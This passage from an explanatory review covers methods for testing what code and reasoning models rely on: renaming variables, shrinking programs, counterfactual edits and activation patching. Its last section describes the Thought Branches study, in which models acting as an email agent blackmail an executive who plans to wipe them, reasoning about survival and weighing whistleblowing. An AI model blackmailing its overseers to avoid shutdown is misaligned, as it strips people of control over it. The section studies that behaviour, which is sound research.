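| Natural, chosen by a model | `output` | Mostly kept | Ordinary code |

A model that generates a natural new name may produce a synonym of the old one, which leaves much of the information in place, as infilling a predictable word does.

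Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared similar names, placeholders and misleading names taken from an unrelated "donor" program. They mostly used models from 2024 or earlier. These are GPT-4o-mini's percentages of correct answers on three of their tasks.

| Names | Matching code to a description | Completing a function | Inferring a variable's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3 | 88.2 | 82.6 |
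| Similar | 84.7 | 76.4 | not tested |
| Placeholder | 79.7 | 83.9 | 79.5 |
| Misleading | 67.9 | 73.2 | 84.9 |

All four models tested completed functions better with placeholders than with similar names, so a natural name is not always the mildest replacement. Perhaps a near-synonym is slightly misleading in a way that a placeholder like `var0` is not.

The low scores with misleading names could be a general reaction to unusual code, so Shen and colleagues also checked whether the errors resembled the donor program. Summaries of the misleadingly named programs were closest to the correct description, but they were closer to the donor's description than to a random one. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to finish a function that computes how far numbers lie from their mean, under borrowed names such as `even_odd_count`, and it wrote code that counted even and odd numbers. Unusual code alone would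 not push errors towards the donor program, so this pattern is much better evidence for an effect of names than a fall in accuracy is.

The type column comes from a control task. Shen and colleagues chose 317 variables whose type (text, list, whole number and so on) was already clear from the surrounding code and, in each case, renamed only that variable. The renaming did not significantly change the performance of any of the three models tested. In the matching task, by contrast, a descriptive name is legitimate evidence of what the code is for. However, the control is a milder intervention because it changes one name instead of nearly all of them.

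Some names refer to functions defined outside the code the model can see. Renaming these safely requires adding a line that links the new name to the old function. To measure the effect of this second change, Shen and colleagues inserted similar dead code without renaming anything. This alone lowered GPT-3.5's matching accuracy from 78.3% to 64.0%, while the other three models lost less than a point. Without this control, they would have attributed GPT-3.5's 14-point drop to the renaming.

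*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) tested small models on output prediction, where the code always determines the answer. The best of them, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. Most of the loss came from the JavaScript functions. This model evidently didn't need informative names, but false ones could mislead it. "Relies on names" could mean either that a model needs informative names or that false ones mislead it, and a study that uses only one kind of replacement can't distinguish the two.

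Le and colleagues compared the models with 50 students who had done the same 20 tasks. The most experienced students did best with misleading names, answering 56% correctly, compared with 40% with the original names. The reported 56% fits 15 correct answers out of 27, a small enough sample that the difference may be chance.

Wrong names can also mislead newer models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed obfuscated code. The paper cites earlier work on small code models, in which misleading or shuffled names did more harm than random strings.

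Replacing the names of local variables with other natural names had the largest effect. Rabbi and Yang used CodeBERT, a small language model for code, to help choose a natural new name for one local variable in each buggy Java program. The success rate of five older bug-fixing models fell by 50% to 57%. When they renamed a function's parameter in the same way, success changed by less than 6% in either direction. They suggest that the models had learned to rely on patterns in variable names, but this doesn't explain why renaming parameters had so little effect. The two tests also used different sets of bugs.

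### Testing many variants at once

A result that depends on one choice of names or one rewritten loop may not hold for the next choice. Mahmud and colleagues propose that researchers specify a whole distribution of variants. They designed a small programming language, VDL, for this purpose. A VDL program chooses at random which transformations to apply, in which files and at how many places, so each run produces a different variant of the same code base. The quantity of interest is

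Δ = p(original) − E[p(variant)],

where p is the probability that a model completes its task and E is the average over the distribution.

They applied this to coding agents, models that read files, run commands and edit code to resolve a reported issue. Their program picked three of the 14 transformations and rewrote the files that the correct fix would change, plus a random selection of other files. Agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so each agent attempted each task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 variants. With 54 tasks and eight agents (four models, each in two software frameworks), this came to 17,280 attempts.

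Success rates fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in six of 16 combinations of model, framework and benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest fall in one framework, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of it. In the other framework, the same model lost less than any other on the same benchmark. The results therefore don't support ranking the models themselves by robustness.

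Like the effect of a fixed rewriting prompt on prose, Δ reflects all the changes together. Two of the transformations here insert decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing words from the issue. In one task, Opus searched for such a word, found several dead strings and was misled. The transformations preserved the program's behaviour but changed the results of a text search, so equivalent behaviour is not enough for isolation when an agent searches files.

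Agents also noticed that something was wrong. In one task, MiniMax M2.5 looked at the project's history, saw that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version. This undid the intervention, so the attempt gave little evidence about the effect of the rewritten code. Agents had often done this, so Mahmud and colleagues limited how many files the decoys could affect. To describe ordinary use, an experimenter could write a VDL program that makes only the changes developers make, and about as often.

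### Whether the same computation runs

These studies compare outputs, which can agree even if the model computed them differently. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked inside three small Llama 3 models from 2024 as they solved the same calculations written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. Accuracy varied greatly with the form. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of multiplications in symbols, 65.3% as word problems and 96.9% as code.

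For each form, they used activation patching from runs on different calculations to find the individual neurons that mattered most to correct answers. They then took the neurons that ranked near the top in all three forms. To test whether these shared neurons were sufficient, they replaced all the other neurons in the later layers with average values and computed

faithfulness = (s_kept − s_none) / (s_full − s_none).

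Here s is the model's raw score for the correct answer, divided by its highest raw score for any token. The subscripts refer to three versions of the model: one with only the shared neurons kept in its later layers, one with everything averaged out, and the intact model. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model when the researchers selected from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Faithfulness fell quickly when they removed only the shared neurons, but removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

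The first result is weaker than it sounds. The "kept" model retains all its early layers and attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, while the "none" model loses them, so some of the recovered score may come from parts that Naganna and colleagues never selected. Random neurons recovered less, so the shared ones do contribute, but only as part of an otherwise largely intact network.

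They also took calculations that the model got right when written as code but wrong when written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activation values in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

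The copied activations may already have contained the answer. They came from layer 16 onwards, and a simple classifier could usually recover the answer from the model's internal state from layer 19 onwards. If the activations contained a finished answer, copying them would correct the error even if the model had calculated that answer differently in each form. Naganna and colleagues used a donor run with different numbers as a control, but counting corrections can't settle this, because that run should fail to supply the right answer whether the activations carry a finished answer or an earlier step in the calculation.

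For more direct evidence of what the shared neurons do, Naganna and colleagues classified each one by the patterns it responds to, such as results within a certain range or with a certain remainder. On average, only 30.6% of these neurons in Llama-3-8B had exactly the same classification in all three forms. Random assignment would give 1% to 5%, and most of the remaining neurons had partly overlapping classifications, so the neurons respond to partly similar patterns across the three forms.

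The analysis covers only the last token of the prompt, after the model has read the symbols, story or code. Earlier work cited by Naganna and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying numbers to this position in plain sums are not enough for word problems or code. The three forms may therefore reach similar late neurons by different routes. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a program's names change, since each code prompt expressed a single calculation and none was repeated with new names.

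## Shortening programs and changing what they compute

Renaming variables or restructuring loops can show that a model's answer depends on a program's form. To find out which parts of the program the model needs, researchers delete some of them or change what the code computes. The original answer may then no longer be correct, which makes a changed output harder to interpret.

### Deleting code until the prediction changes

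Programmers use delta debugging to shrink an input that makes their software fail, deleting pieces and keeping any shorter version that still causes the failure. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, applied the same search to models of code. Their tool, SIVAND, keeps any shorter program for which the model still makes its original prediction. Input reduction does much the same with questions in prose.

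The search divides the program into two parts and tests whether either part alone keeps the prediction. If neither does, it makes the parts smaller, tests each one alone, and then tests the program without each one. Whenever a shorter version keeps the prediction, the search continues from that version. It stops when it can't remove any single token without changing the prediction.

Suppose a model that guesses function names predicts `add` for `def f(a, b): return a + b`. Suppose also that it predicts `add` for any text that contains both `return` and `+`. The search then goes as follows.

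| Text so far | Next successful deletion |
|---|---|
| `def f(a, b): return a + b` | The first half, `def f(a, b` |
| `): return a + b` | `)` |
| `: return a + b` | `:` |
| `return a + b` | `a` |
| `return + b` | `b` |
| `return +` | None |

Here the search finds exactly the two tokens that matter. With a real model, nobody knows the rule beforehand, and making the deletions in a different order might leave a different fragment.

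One of the real programs was a method from an Android app, which the 2019 model Code2Vec correctly named `onCreate`. SIVAND cut it down to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` by deleting single characters. Removing the Android-specific code barely lowered the model's confidence, which was still 0.98. Confidence then fell to 0.46, rose to 0.86 as the search deleted more, and ended at 0.79. The remaining clue was a call to another method named `onCreate`.

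On average, SIVAND removed 61% to 62% of the removable tokens for two models that name methods, and 89% to 94% for two that look for misused variables. It could remove about as much without changing the prediction whether the prediction was wrong or correct. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the models rely on a few simple patterns and make little use of the function as a whole. The fragments show that a few tokens are enough to produce the prediction, but not that the model ignores the other tokens when it has the complete program.

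### Keeping every candidate parseable

Code2Vec can only process programs that parse (follow the language's grammar), which affects which tokens survive. On average, a search for Code2Vec tried 351 shortened programs. Of these, 37 parsed, and about 34 of those kept the prediction, so nearly all the rejections were due to grammar. In the example above, a search limited to parseable code would end at `def f(): return +b`. The `b` survives only because Python requires something after the plus sign, but a reader might think the prediction depended on it.

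*Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, 2022) replaced delta debugging with a method called Perses. Perses parses the program into a syntax tree, with each statement or expression as a branch. It deletes a branch only if the remaining program still parses and the model's prediction stays the same, and it repeats this until it can't delete any more. Perses removed about 20% more tokens than delta debugging and needed about five successful deletions per program instead of 20 or more.

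For each of ten common method names, the researchers listed the tokens that survived in at least half of the shortened programs. The lists differed between the two searches.

| Method name and model | Survivors of delta debugging | Survivors of Perses |
|---|---|---|
| `equals`, Code2Vec | `if`, `boolean`, `Object`, `o`, `obj`, `other`, `instanceof`, `Stock` | `boolean`, `Object`, `return`, `o`, `obj` |
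| `hashCode`, Code2Vec | `int`, `hashCode`, `0`, `result`, `null` | `int`, `Override`, `result`, `final`, `prime` |
| `toString`, Code2Seq | `String`, `toString`, `if` | `String`, `return` |
| `setUp`, Code2Seq | `void`, `throws`, `Exception`, `setUp` | `void` |

The 2021 explanation for `onCreate`, that the model looks for the method's name in its body, is consistent with the results of both delta debugging and Perses. The delta debugging lists suggest the same explanation for `hashCode`, `toString` and `setUp`, but the Perses lists for these methods don't include the name, so the models could evidently predict these names without seeing them in the body.

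The last row also shows that a surviving token may explain little about the model's choice. For Code2Seq, a close relative of Code2Vec, `void` is the only common survivor for both `setUp` and `init`, and it is listed for six of the ten names, so it can't be what makes the model choose `setUp` over `init`. The choice must depend on tokens that vary from program to program, or on what the model predicts when it has almost no input.

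Code2Seq predicted the name `main` for one program, and shortening the program in three ways gave three explanations. Deleting characters left the identifier `Main` in the body, deleting tokens pointed to the argument `args`, and deleting branches left the method's signature. Rabin and colleagues present these as additional explanations of one prediction. They are better understood as three fragments that are each sufficient for the prediction, so none of the three clues is necessary.

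The 2022 paper also tested complete programs, which gives better evidence about ordinary predictions. Replacing one variable's name with `var` changed Code2Seq's prediction 14% of the time, or 38% when the name was on the list of names left after Perses's reductions. Reduction had therefore found influential names, although replacing one still left most predictions unchanged. Renaming variables in the shortened programs changed 65% of predictions, but Perses had already removed everything it could from those programs, so their predictions were bound to be easy to change.

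Code that parses can still be off-distribution. `void f(String args) {}` is valid Java, but hardly anyone would write it. These models were also small and each learned one task. Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour suggested that training on many tasks might discourage such shortcuts.

### The smallest plausible edit that changes the answer

Infilling leaves code more ordinary than deletion does. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) used infilling on three models that reviewed proposed code changes at Facebook. One model predicted whether a change would slow the software down.

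The search hides one token, has a language model suggest replacements, and runs the reviewing model on each result. If no replacement changes the prediction, the search hides a second token along with the most promising first one, and so on. It replaces every occurrence of a name, because engineers had found partial replacements useless.

In the main example, a programmer's change calls a function named `genHandle`, and the model predicts a slowdown. If the change calls `genSimple` instead, the model no longer predicts a slowdown. The programmer learns that the call is the likely problem and can ignore the rest of the change. Replacing a returned value with `await 5` might also reverse the prediction, but this edit is nonsense, so the programmer would learn little about the original code from it.

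Cito and colleagues set three conditions for an edit that explains a prediction:

1. The model's prediction changes.
2. The correct answer changes too.
3. The edited program is natural, in that it could have come from the same distribution as the original.

If an edit changes the prediction but not the correct answer, it shows only that the model is fragile. The search can't check whether the correct answer stayed the same, because nobody knows whether the edited program would really be slow. Cito and colleagues argue that if the model is accurate on natural programs, its prediction can be used in place of the correct answer.

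This argument overlooks that the search reports only edits that change the prediction. Suppose the model is right on 95% of natural programs, and the search tries 1,000 natural edits, of which 20 change the correct answer. The model's prediction changes correctly for 19 of those. If its prediction also changes wrongly for 5% of the other 980, that adds 49 edits, so 72% of the reported "explanations" expose fragility. The real proportions may be better or worse, but high average accuracy doesn't ensure that most reported edits change the correct answer.

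The second condition matters to a programmer who wants to repair the code. It matters less to a researcher who wants to know what affects the model's predictions, since a natural edit that makes the model wrong is still informative. For example, Cito and colleagues explain a prediction of the model that tracks unsafe data by the model's use of the variable name `content`. If the search replaces that name everywhere, as their rule requires, the data still go to the same places, so the correct answer doesn't change. Their definition classes this as fragility, but it reveals more about how the model works than many proper explanations would.

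The evidence from users is encouraging but limited. Three engineers and researchers reviewed 30 predictions with explanations, found 25 of the explanations useful, and correctly judged whether the model was right in 26 cases. They often recognized a wrong prediction because the edit made no sense. The study did not compare them with people who saw only the predictions, so it is unclear how much the explanations helped.

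In a second test, Cito and colleagues compared explanations with reasons that experts had written down. For ten of 11 code changes, at least one of the top five explanations shared half or more of its tokens with the expert's reasons. A search that deleted tokens found no explanation for four of the 11. But the comparison favoured infilling, because the researchers had started with 30 changes and dropped every one where infilling failed to change the prediction within five tokens.

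### Changing control flow or data flow

These searches discover which edit to make as they go, whereas Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) chose the concept first in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*. They altered correct solutions to programming problems without changing what each one does, and confirmed that each still passed its tests. They then cut the original and altered versions at the same place and had a model complete both. The full programs behave alike, but the unfinished ones may need different completions.

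Suppose a factorial function contains `if n == 0:` followed by `return 1`, with the recursive case under `else`. One of the edits reverses the condition to `if n != 0:` and swaps the two cases. The model receives the program only up to the condition, so `return 1` is a correct next line only in the original version.

They tested ten models from the generation of Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Reversing the condition changed whether the completion passed its tests in 16% to 25% of cases on two sets of short problems, and in 26% to 33% on contest problems. Editing data flow, by giving a variable a random new name from its second assignment onwards, changed the result in 18% to 34% of cases on contest problems. Swapping two independent statements, which doesn't alter the completion the model has to write, changed the result in only 5% to 13% of cases.

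Hooda and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully understand control flow and data flow, but another of their results complicates this. StarCoder's success fell by 16.9 points when `>` became `<=` and by 1.5 when `<=` became `>`, though both edits require the same logical step. `>` is 3.8 times as common as `<=` in StarCoder's training data, which they see as a sign of memorisation. Reversing a condition may also put the two cases in an order that programmers seldom use. The edit therefore changes how familiar the code is as well as its control flow, so the 16.9-point drop can't all be due to a failure of logic.

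### Estimating effects without editing

A researcher can also compare programs that already differ in the property of interest. Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, did this with a method called do-code, which has four steps. The researcher draws a graph of what causes what, derives from it which variables to hold constant, estimates the effect, and tests whether the estimate survives changes to the data. For a property t, an outcome Y and confounders z, such as length or the number of loops, the second step gives

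p(Y | do(t)) = Σ p(Y | t, z) × p(z), summed over z.

Palacio and colleagues compared buggy methods with their repaired versions. For a small GPT-2 model trained on Java, the distributions of prediction error on the two sets were 0.67 apart, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. After adjustment for confounders, the average effect of repairing the code was −0.0002. They conclude that bugs don't explain the model's performance and that confounders produced the apparent connection.

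The two figures don't support that conclusion by themselves because they measure different things. Two distributions can differ greatly in shape and still have nearly the same average. Also, some of the variables may be mediators, like the patient's sore throat, rather than confounders. For example, a repair that adds a check for missing values also makes the method longer, so length should not be held constant. In another comparison, of code with and without comments, the adjusted effect was again near zero, but the estimate failed the final step, so Palacio and colleagues drew no causal conclusion.

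### Separating the parts of a prompt

A prompt that asks for a program usually mixes English with code. In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) divide it into the English description, the structure of the code, the names in the code, and examples of inputs with their outputs. They measure each part's total effect by removing it, except that they replace the function's name with a standard one. To measure what they call the direct effect, they change a part's wording while keeping its meaning, by adding dead code, putting a prefix on the function's name, or replacing an example such as `f(2) == 4` with the pair `f(2) >= 4` and `f(2) <= 4`.

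GPT-4 Turbo solved 81.71% of problems on the HumanEval+ benchmark and 72.68% on the mMBPP+ benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points these scores fell after each edit.

| Part of the prompt | Removed, HumanEval+ | Removed, mMBPP+ | Reworded, HumanEval+ | Reworded, mMBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 42.08 | 19.05 | 1.22 | 4.26 |
| Code structure | 1.83 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 4.01 |
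| Function name | 18.91 | 42.86 | 1.83 | 2.76 |
| Examples | 5.49 | 12.28 | 2.44 | 6.26 |

A description and an informative name can each make up for the loss of the other, so the effect of removing one depends on the information left in the other. The removal columns therefore don't show each part's share of the model's success. On mMBPP+, they add up to 75.44 points, which is more than the model's original score.

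The large effect of names on mMBPP+ may also arise because a test that calls a function by its new name will fail if the model has used the old one, even if the code is otherwise correct. After the researchers standardised the names, runtime errors made up a much larger share of the failures and wrong results a smaller one. GPT-4 Turbo still used the original function name in 7.2% of cases, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence that it had memorised the benchmark.

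Gupta and colleagues consider the direct effects spurious because the meaning stays the same. But two inequalities are harder to understand than one equation, and a person might also make mistakes with them. In one case, adding dead code raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on 55 Java problems by 18.18 points, apparently because the model became less likely to invent a class name.

### Making the words and the code disagree

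The most tightly controlled of these edits changes only one word or one piece of code. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote three versions each of 45 short Python functions. In the aligned version, the words and the code agree. For example, a function labelled as a check for even numbers compares a remainder with 0. The second version changes "even" to "odd" and leaves the code unchanged. The third keeps "even" and changes the 0 to 1.

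Four models from 2023 and 2024 predicted each function's output. The table gives the percentage of predictions that matched what the code returns.

| Model | Aligned | Word changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

The average drop was 39.7 points. Many of the wrong answers were those the misleading word suggested, and some models gave more of these than correct answers. These errors, like those that resembled a donor program, suggest that the words themselves affected the answers.

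The size of the drop depends partly on how Abdelsalam and colleagues selected the pairs. They kept a pair only if at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and then followed the misleading word in the other version, which guarantees that at least a quarter of all comparisons go from right to wrong. The figures therefore show that such conflicts can mislead these models, but not how often a typical conflict would.

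The second version is the cleaner test because the code and the correct answer stay the same. The third version has different code, which may be harder to follow even without a misleading label. Llama 3.1 lost 20 points when the word changed and 40 when the code did. In a fourth version, with both "odd" and 1, the words and code would agree again, so it would show how much of that difference comes from the code itself.

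The models also wrote three assertions, or checks of expected outputs, for each function. The share that passed on the function fell by 18.5 to 31.9 percentage points when the word changed and by 30.3 to 43.9 when the code changed. These failures are harder to call mistakes, because if a function labelled as a check for even numbers returns true for odd ones, the code may well contain a bug, and a test based on the label would catch it. Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that no independent specification defines what the function should do. They also found that up to 15% of assertions used inputs for which both interpretations give the same result, so those assertions could not reveal the conflict.

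### Where the conflict appears inside the model

To locate the conflict, they patched activations from one version's run into the other's, one layer and position at a time. A recovery score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the model's preference all the way to the other version's answer. The models have 28 or 32 layers.

| Position of the copied activation | Layer with the strongest effect | Median recovery |
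|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Influential tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token of the prompt | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

Abdelsalam and colleagues interpret this as the information entering at the changed token, reaching a few tokens in the middle of the program, and then collecting at the end. The order was the same when the models wrote tests, with an additional stage at layers 11 to 13 in the part of the test already written.

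The first and last rows would look much like this for almost any pair of prompts. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the changed tokens, so copying those activations amounts to swapping the input. After the last layer, the model computes its next token from the final position alone, so copying that activation must transfer the whole preference. The middle row is the main finding. In one example, the prompts differed at the word "odd", but copying the activation at the code's `0` also shifted the answer. Half the runs had no more than one such token. The figure of 0.52 is somewhat inflated because the researchers counted only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3 and used each one's best layer.

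As usual with patching, the results show what is sufficient to shift the answer between two particular prompts, but they don't show how the model handles ordinary, consistent programs.

### What equal token counts leave out

Patching compares matching positions, so both versions need the same number of tokens. Abdelsalam and colleagues required this in all four models, each with its own tokenizer, and allowed only one or two small changes per pair. Swapping "even" for "odd" is easy under these rules. Changing "even" to "not even" adds a word, and a longer name may split into two tokens in one model and three in another. The rules therefore make it easier to use short, common words with an equally short opposite, which are probably the cues that models have learned best.

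They also rule out most of the ways documentation goes wrong in practice. A programmer may add a special case without updating the comment, or delete a check that the comment still describes. Both edits change the number of tokens. Abdelsalam and colleagues accept that their method may not transfer to comments that omit side effects, names that describe only part of what a function does, or conflicts spread over several functions.

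But only the patching needs equal lengths, so the models could also have predicted outputs for functions whose comments had gone out of date naturally, whatever their token counts. If accuracy fell about as much on those as on the matched pairs, there would be more reason to think the pattern inside the model is typical too.

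## Editing or resampling a model's written reasoning

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before it answers. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the model's earlier sentences become part of its input. A researcher can stop the model partway, change a sentence and let it continue.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled models' reasoning in a scenario where some models resort to blackmail. An AI agent called Alex handles a company's email. Alex learns from the inbox that Kyle Johnson, the new head of technology, will wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. The researchers took four publicly available models, including DeepSeek R1, and collected 20 chains of thought from each that led to blackmail. For each sentence in these chains, they generated 100 rollouts, which are complete continuations from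 that point to the final response. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six kinds, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail.

### The effect of one sentence

The model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same beginning can lead to many endings. To measure the effect of a sentence Sᵢ, Macar and colleagues keep everything before it and compare two distributions of outcomes. A comes from rollouts that keep Sᵢ, and A′ from rollouts in which the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in its place. The importance of Sᵢ is

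importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)],

where D_KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If 60% of rollouts end in blackmail with the sentence and 40% without it, and there are only two outcomes, the importance is about 0.08.

The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only the rollouts where the new sentence Tᵢ differs in meaning from the original sentence Sᵢ, as judged by embedding similarity. Without this filter, the analysis would include many rollouts that only reword the original sentence, making that sentence look unimportant, as happened when BERT put "stepping" back before "stone".

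The formula comes from *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to maths problems. Earlier studies had interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once, and calculations changed the answer most. With resampling, sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty mattered more. The results differ because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but follow from a plan the model has already made. If the model skips the calculation in one sentence, it will probably do it in the next, so resampling assigns that sentence little importance. Forcing an answer underestimates the plan's importance because the model has had no chance to carry it out.

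### Ideas that come back

A model may also drop an idea and return to it several sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They resample from the sentence and find the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from the matching sentence. The resilience score is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears.

They also define a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance. It uses only rollouts where the idea never returns:

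importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their importance on the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003. If there are two outcomes and the blackmail rate is 60%, that would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points, which could easily occur by chance in 100 rollouts. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher on the stricter measure, though the ordinary measure showed little difference between kinds of sentence.

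The high score for plans is less informative than it looks, because a chain of thought with no sentence resembling a plan to expose Kyle's affair is unlikely to end in blackmail, at least for a model that writes its plans down. The stricter measure also depends on what the model writes after the resampled sentence. Discarding every rollout where an idea returns could leave an unrepresentative set, because whatever prevented the idea from returning may also have changed the outcome. Resampling each time the idea returns reduces this problem but may not remove it.

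This kind of selection would probably exaggerate the measured effect of self-preservation sentences, since chains that never mention survival are presumably less likely to end in blackmail. The near-zero result is therefore fairly convincing evidence that these sentences had little influence.

This result is weaker evidence about the model's motive. The emails still announce the wipe after the researchers remove the sentence, so a model could act to prevent the wipe without writing that it wants to survive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation occurs in these models. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves researchers no text to resample.

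### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the reasoning so far, and off-policy otherwise. On-policy edits are thus the ones that have support.

The researchers compared off-policy and on-policy insertions by adding sentences to a model's reasoning that might deter it from blackmail or, in a second scenario, from whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the approach. The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or from a different run of the same model. For the on-policy version, the model wrote a batch of possible next sentences, and the researchers kept those with the intended meaning.

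Off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while resampled sentences had much larger effects and reduced the behaviour by up to 100% for some targets. The researchers also classified what happened in the 128 characters after each insertion and repeated the test on maths problems. The table gives percentages of insertions.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
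|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 10.7 | 64.7 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 9.7 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, another run | 27.6 | 10.3 | 62.0 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 21.1 | 67.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as they ignored the others. But most of that difference comes from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence and kept its plan. Models changed their plans almost as often after handwritten sentences as after resampled ones, although the handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. After handwritten sentences, the models may often have briefly changed plans and then returned to blackmail.

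Some of the plan shifts were also minor. In one, the inserted sentence was a question about the best approach, and the model switched from exploiting Kyle's personal problems to looking for a technical way to stop the wipe. The comparison doesn't measure how often a model changes its plan within 128 characters without an inserted sentence.

On maths problems, the pattern for ignored sentences reverses, with resampled sentences having no local effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. Resampled sentences still averaged a slightly higher rating for the size of their local effect, at 3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the others.

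### What makes a resampled sentence work

The advantage of resampling as a causal method is that, once the earlier text is fixed, only chance determines which sentence the model writes next, just as chance assigns patients to treatments in a randomized trial. If rollouts that continue with one sentence end in blackmail less often than rollouts that continue with another, and the difference is larger than sampling error would explain, the choice of sentence caused it.

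The same is true when a researcher inserts a sentence by hand. The model receives only tokens, so the same words after the same text lead to the same distribution of endings, whoever wrote them. The larger effects of resampled sentences must therefore come from differences in their wording or position.

The examples suggest that the resampled sentences are more specific than the handwritten ones. In one chain, the model wrote that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The resampled next sentence was "However, that's speculative", which rejects that particular idea. A typical handwritten sentence was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could follow almost anything. A person who read the chain and wrote a more specific objection might have had as much effect as resampling.

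Macar and colleagues let an AI agent compose sentences while it could see the probability the model assigned to them. These sentences were still less effective than resampled ones, so a high probability isn't enough to make an inserted sentence as effective as a resampled one. The result doesn't show whether resampled sentences worked better because they fit the model's own reasoning or because they raised better objections.

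The choice of insertion points could also have favoured resampling. The researchers first chose the five positions in each chain where resampling had the largest effect on the outcome. They found a similar pattern at random positions, so this choice can't explain the whole difference. Another possible bias is harder to rule out. Resampled doubts, unlike handwritten ones, are available only where the model sometimes expresses doubt, and the decision may already be easier to change at those points. A fair comparison would use both kinds of sentence at exactly the same positions.

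Choosing resampled sentences by meaning creates a further problem, because a sentence that expresses doubt usually does something else too. Suppose 60% of rollouts end in blackmail when the next sentence expresses no doubt. Half the doubtful sentences only say "I'm not sure", and these also lead to blackmail 60% of the time. The other half add "I'll write to the board instead", and only 10% of those rollouts end in blackmail. The average for doubtful sentences is 35%, so doubt appears to lower the rate by 25 points, even though the new plan caused the entire drop.

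Each sentence in this example does have an effect, but grouping the sentences under "doubt" doesn't show that doubt causes it. Likewise, asking another model to make an email ruder doesn't isolate rudeness as the cause of any effect. A researcher could compare resampled doubts with and without a new plan, but the two groups might still differ in other ways.

The right intervention depends on the question, so a larger effect is not necessarily a more accurate one. If a company wants to know whether adding a fixed ethical reminder to its model's reasoning will prevent blackmail, it should test that reminder. If the effect is near zero, that is the correct answer, even if the model would be unlikely to write that sentence itself. A researcher who asks what role doubt plays in the model's ordinary reasoning needs to use doubts the model produces when resampled, and to measure how often it produces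 them. If the model expresses doubt in only 1% of rollouts, doubt can prevent blackmail in at most 1% of them.

### How models recover from foreign text

Macar and colleagues argue that off-policy edits can distort a study because the model corrects them. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) studied this correction in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They used 600 maths problems that nine reasoning models could all solve, along with smaller sets of science and logic problems. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points, made one of seven changes and generated eight continuations.

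Two of the changes were meant to be harmless: a correct next step written by another model, and a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three inserted a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the opening of an unrelated chain of thought.

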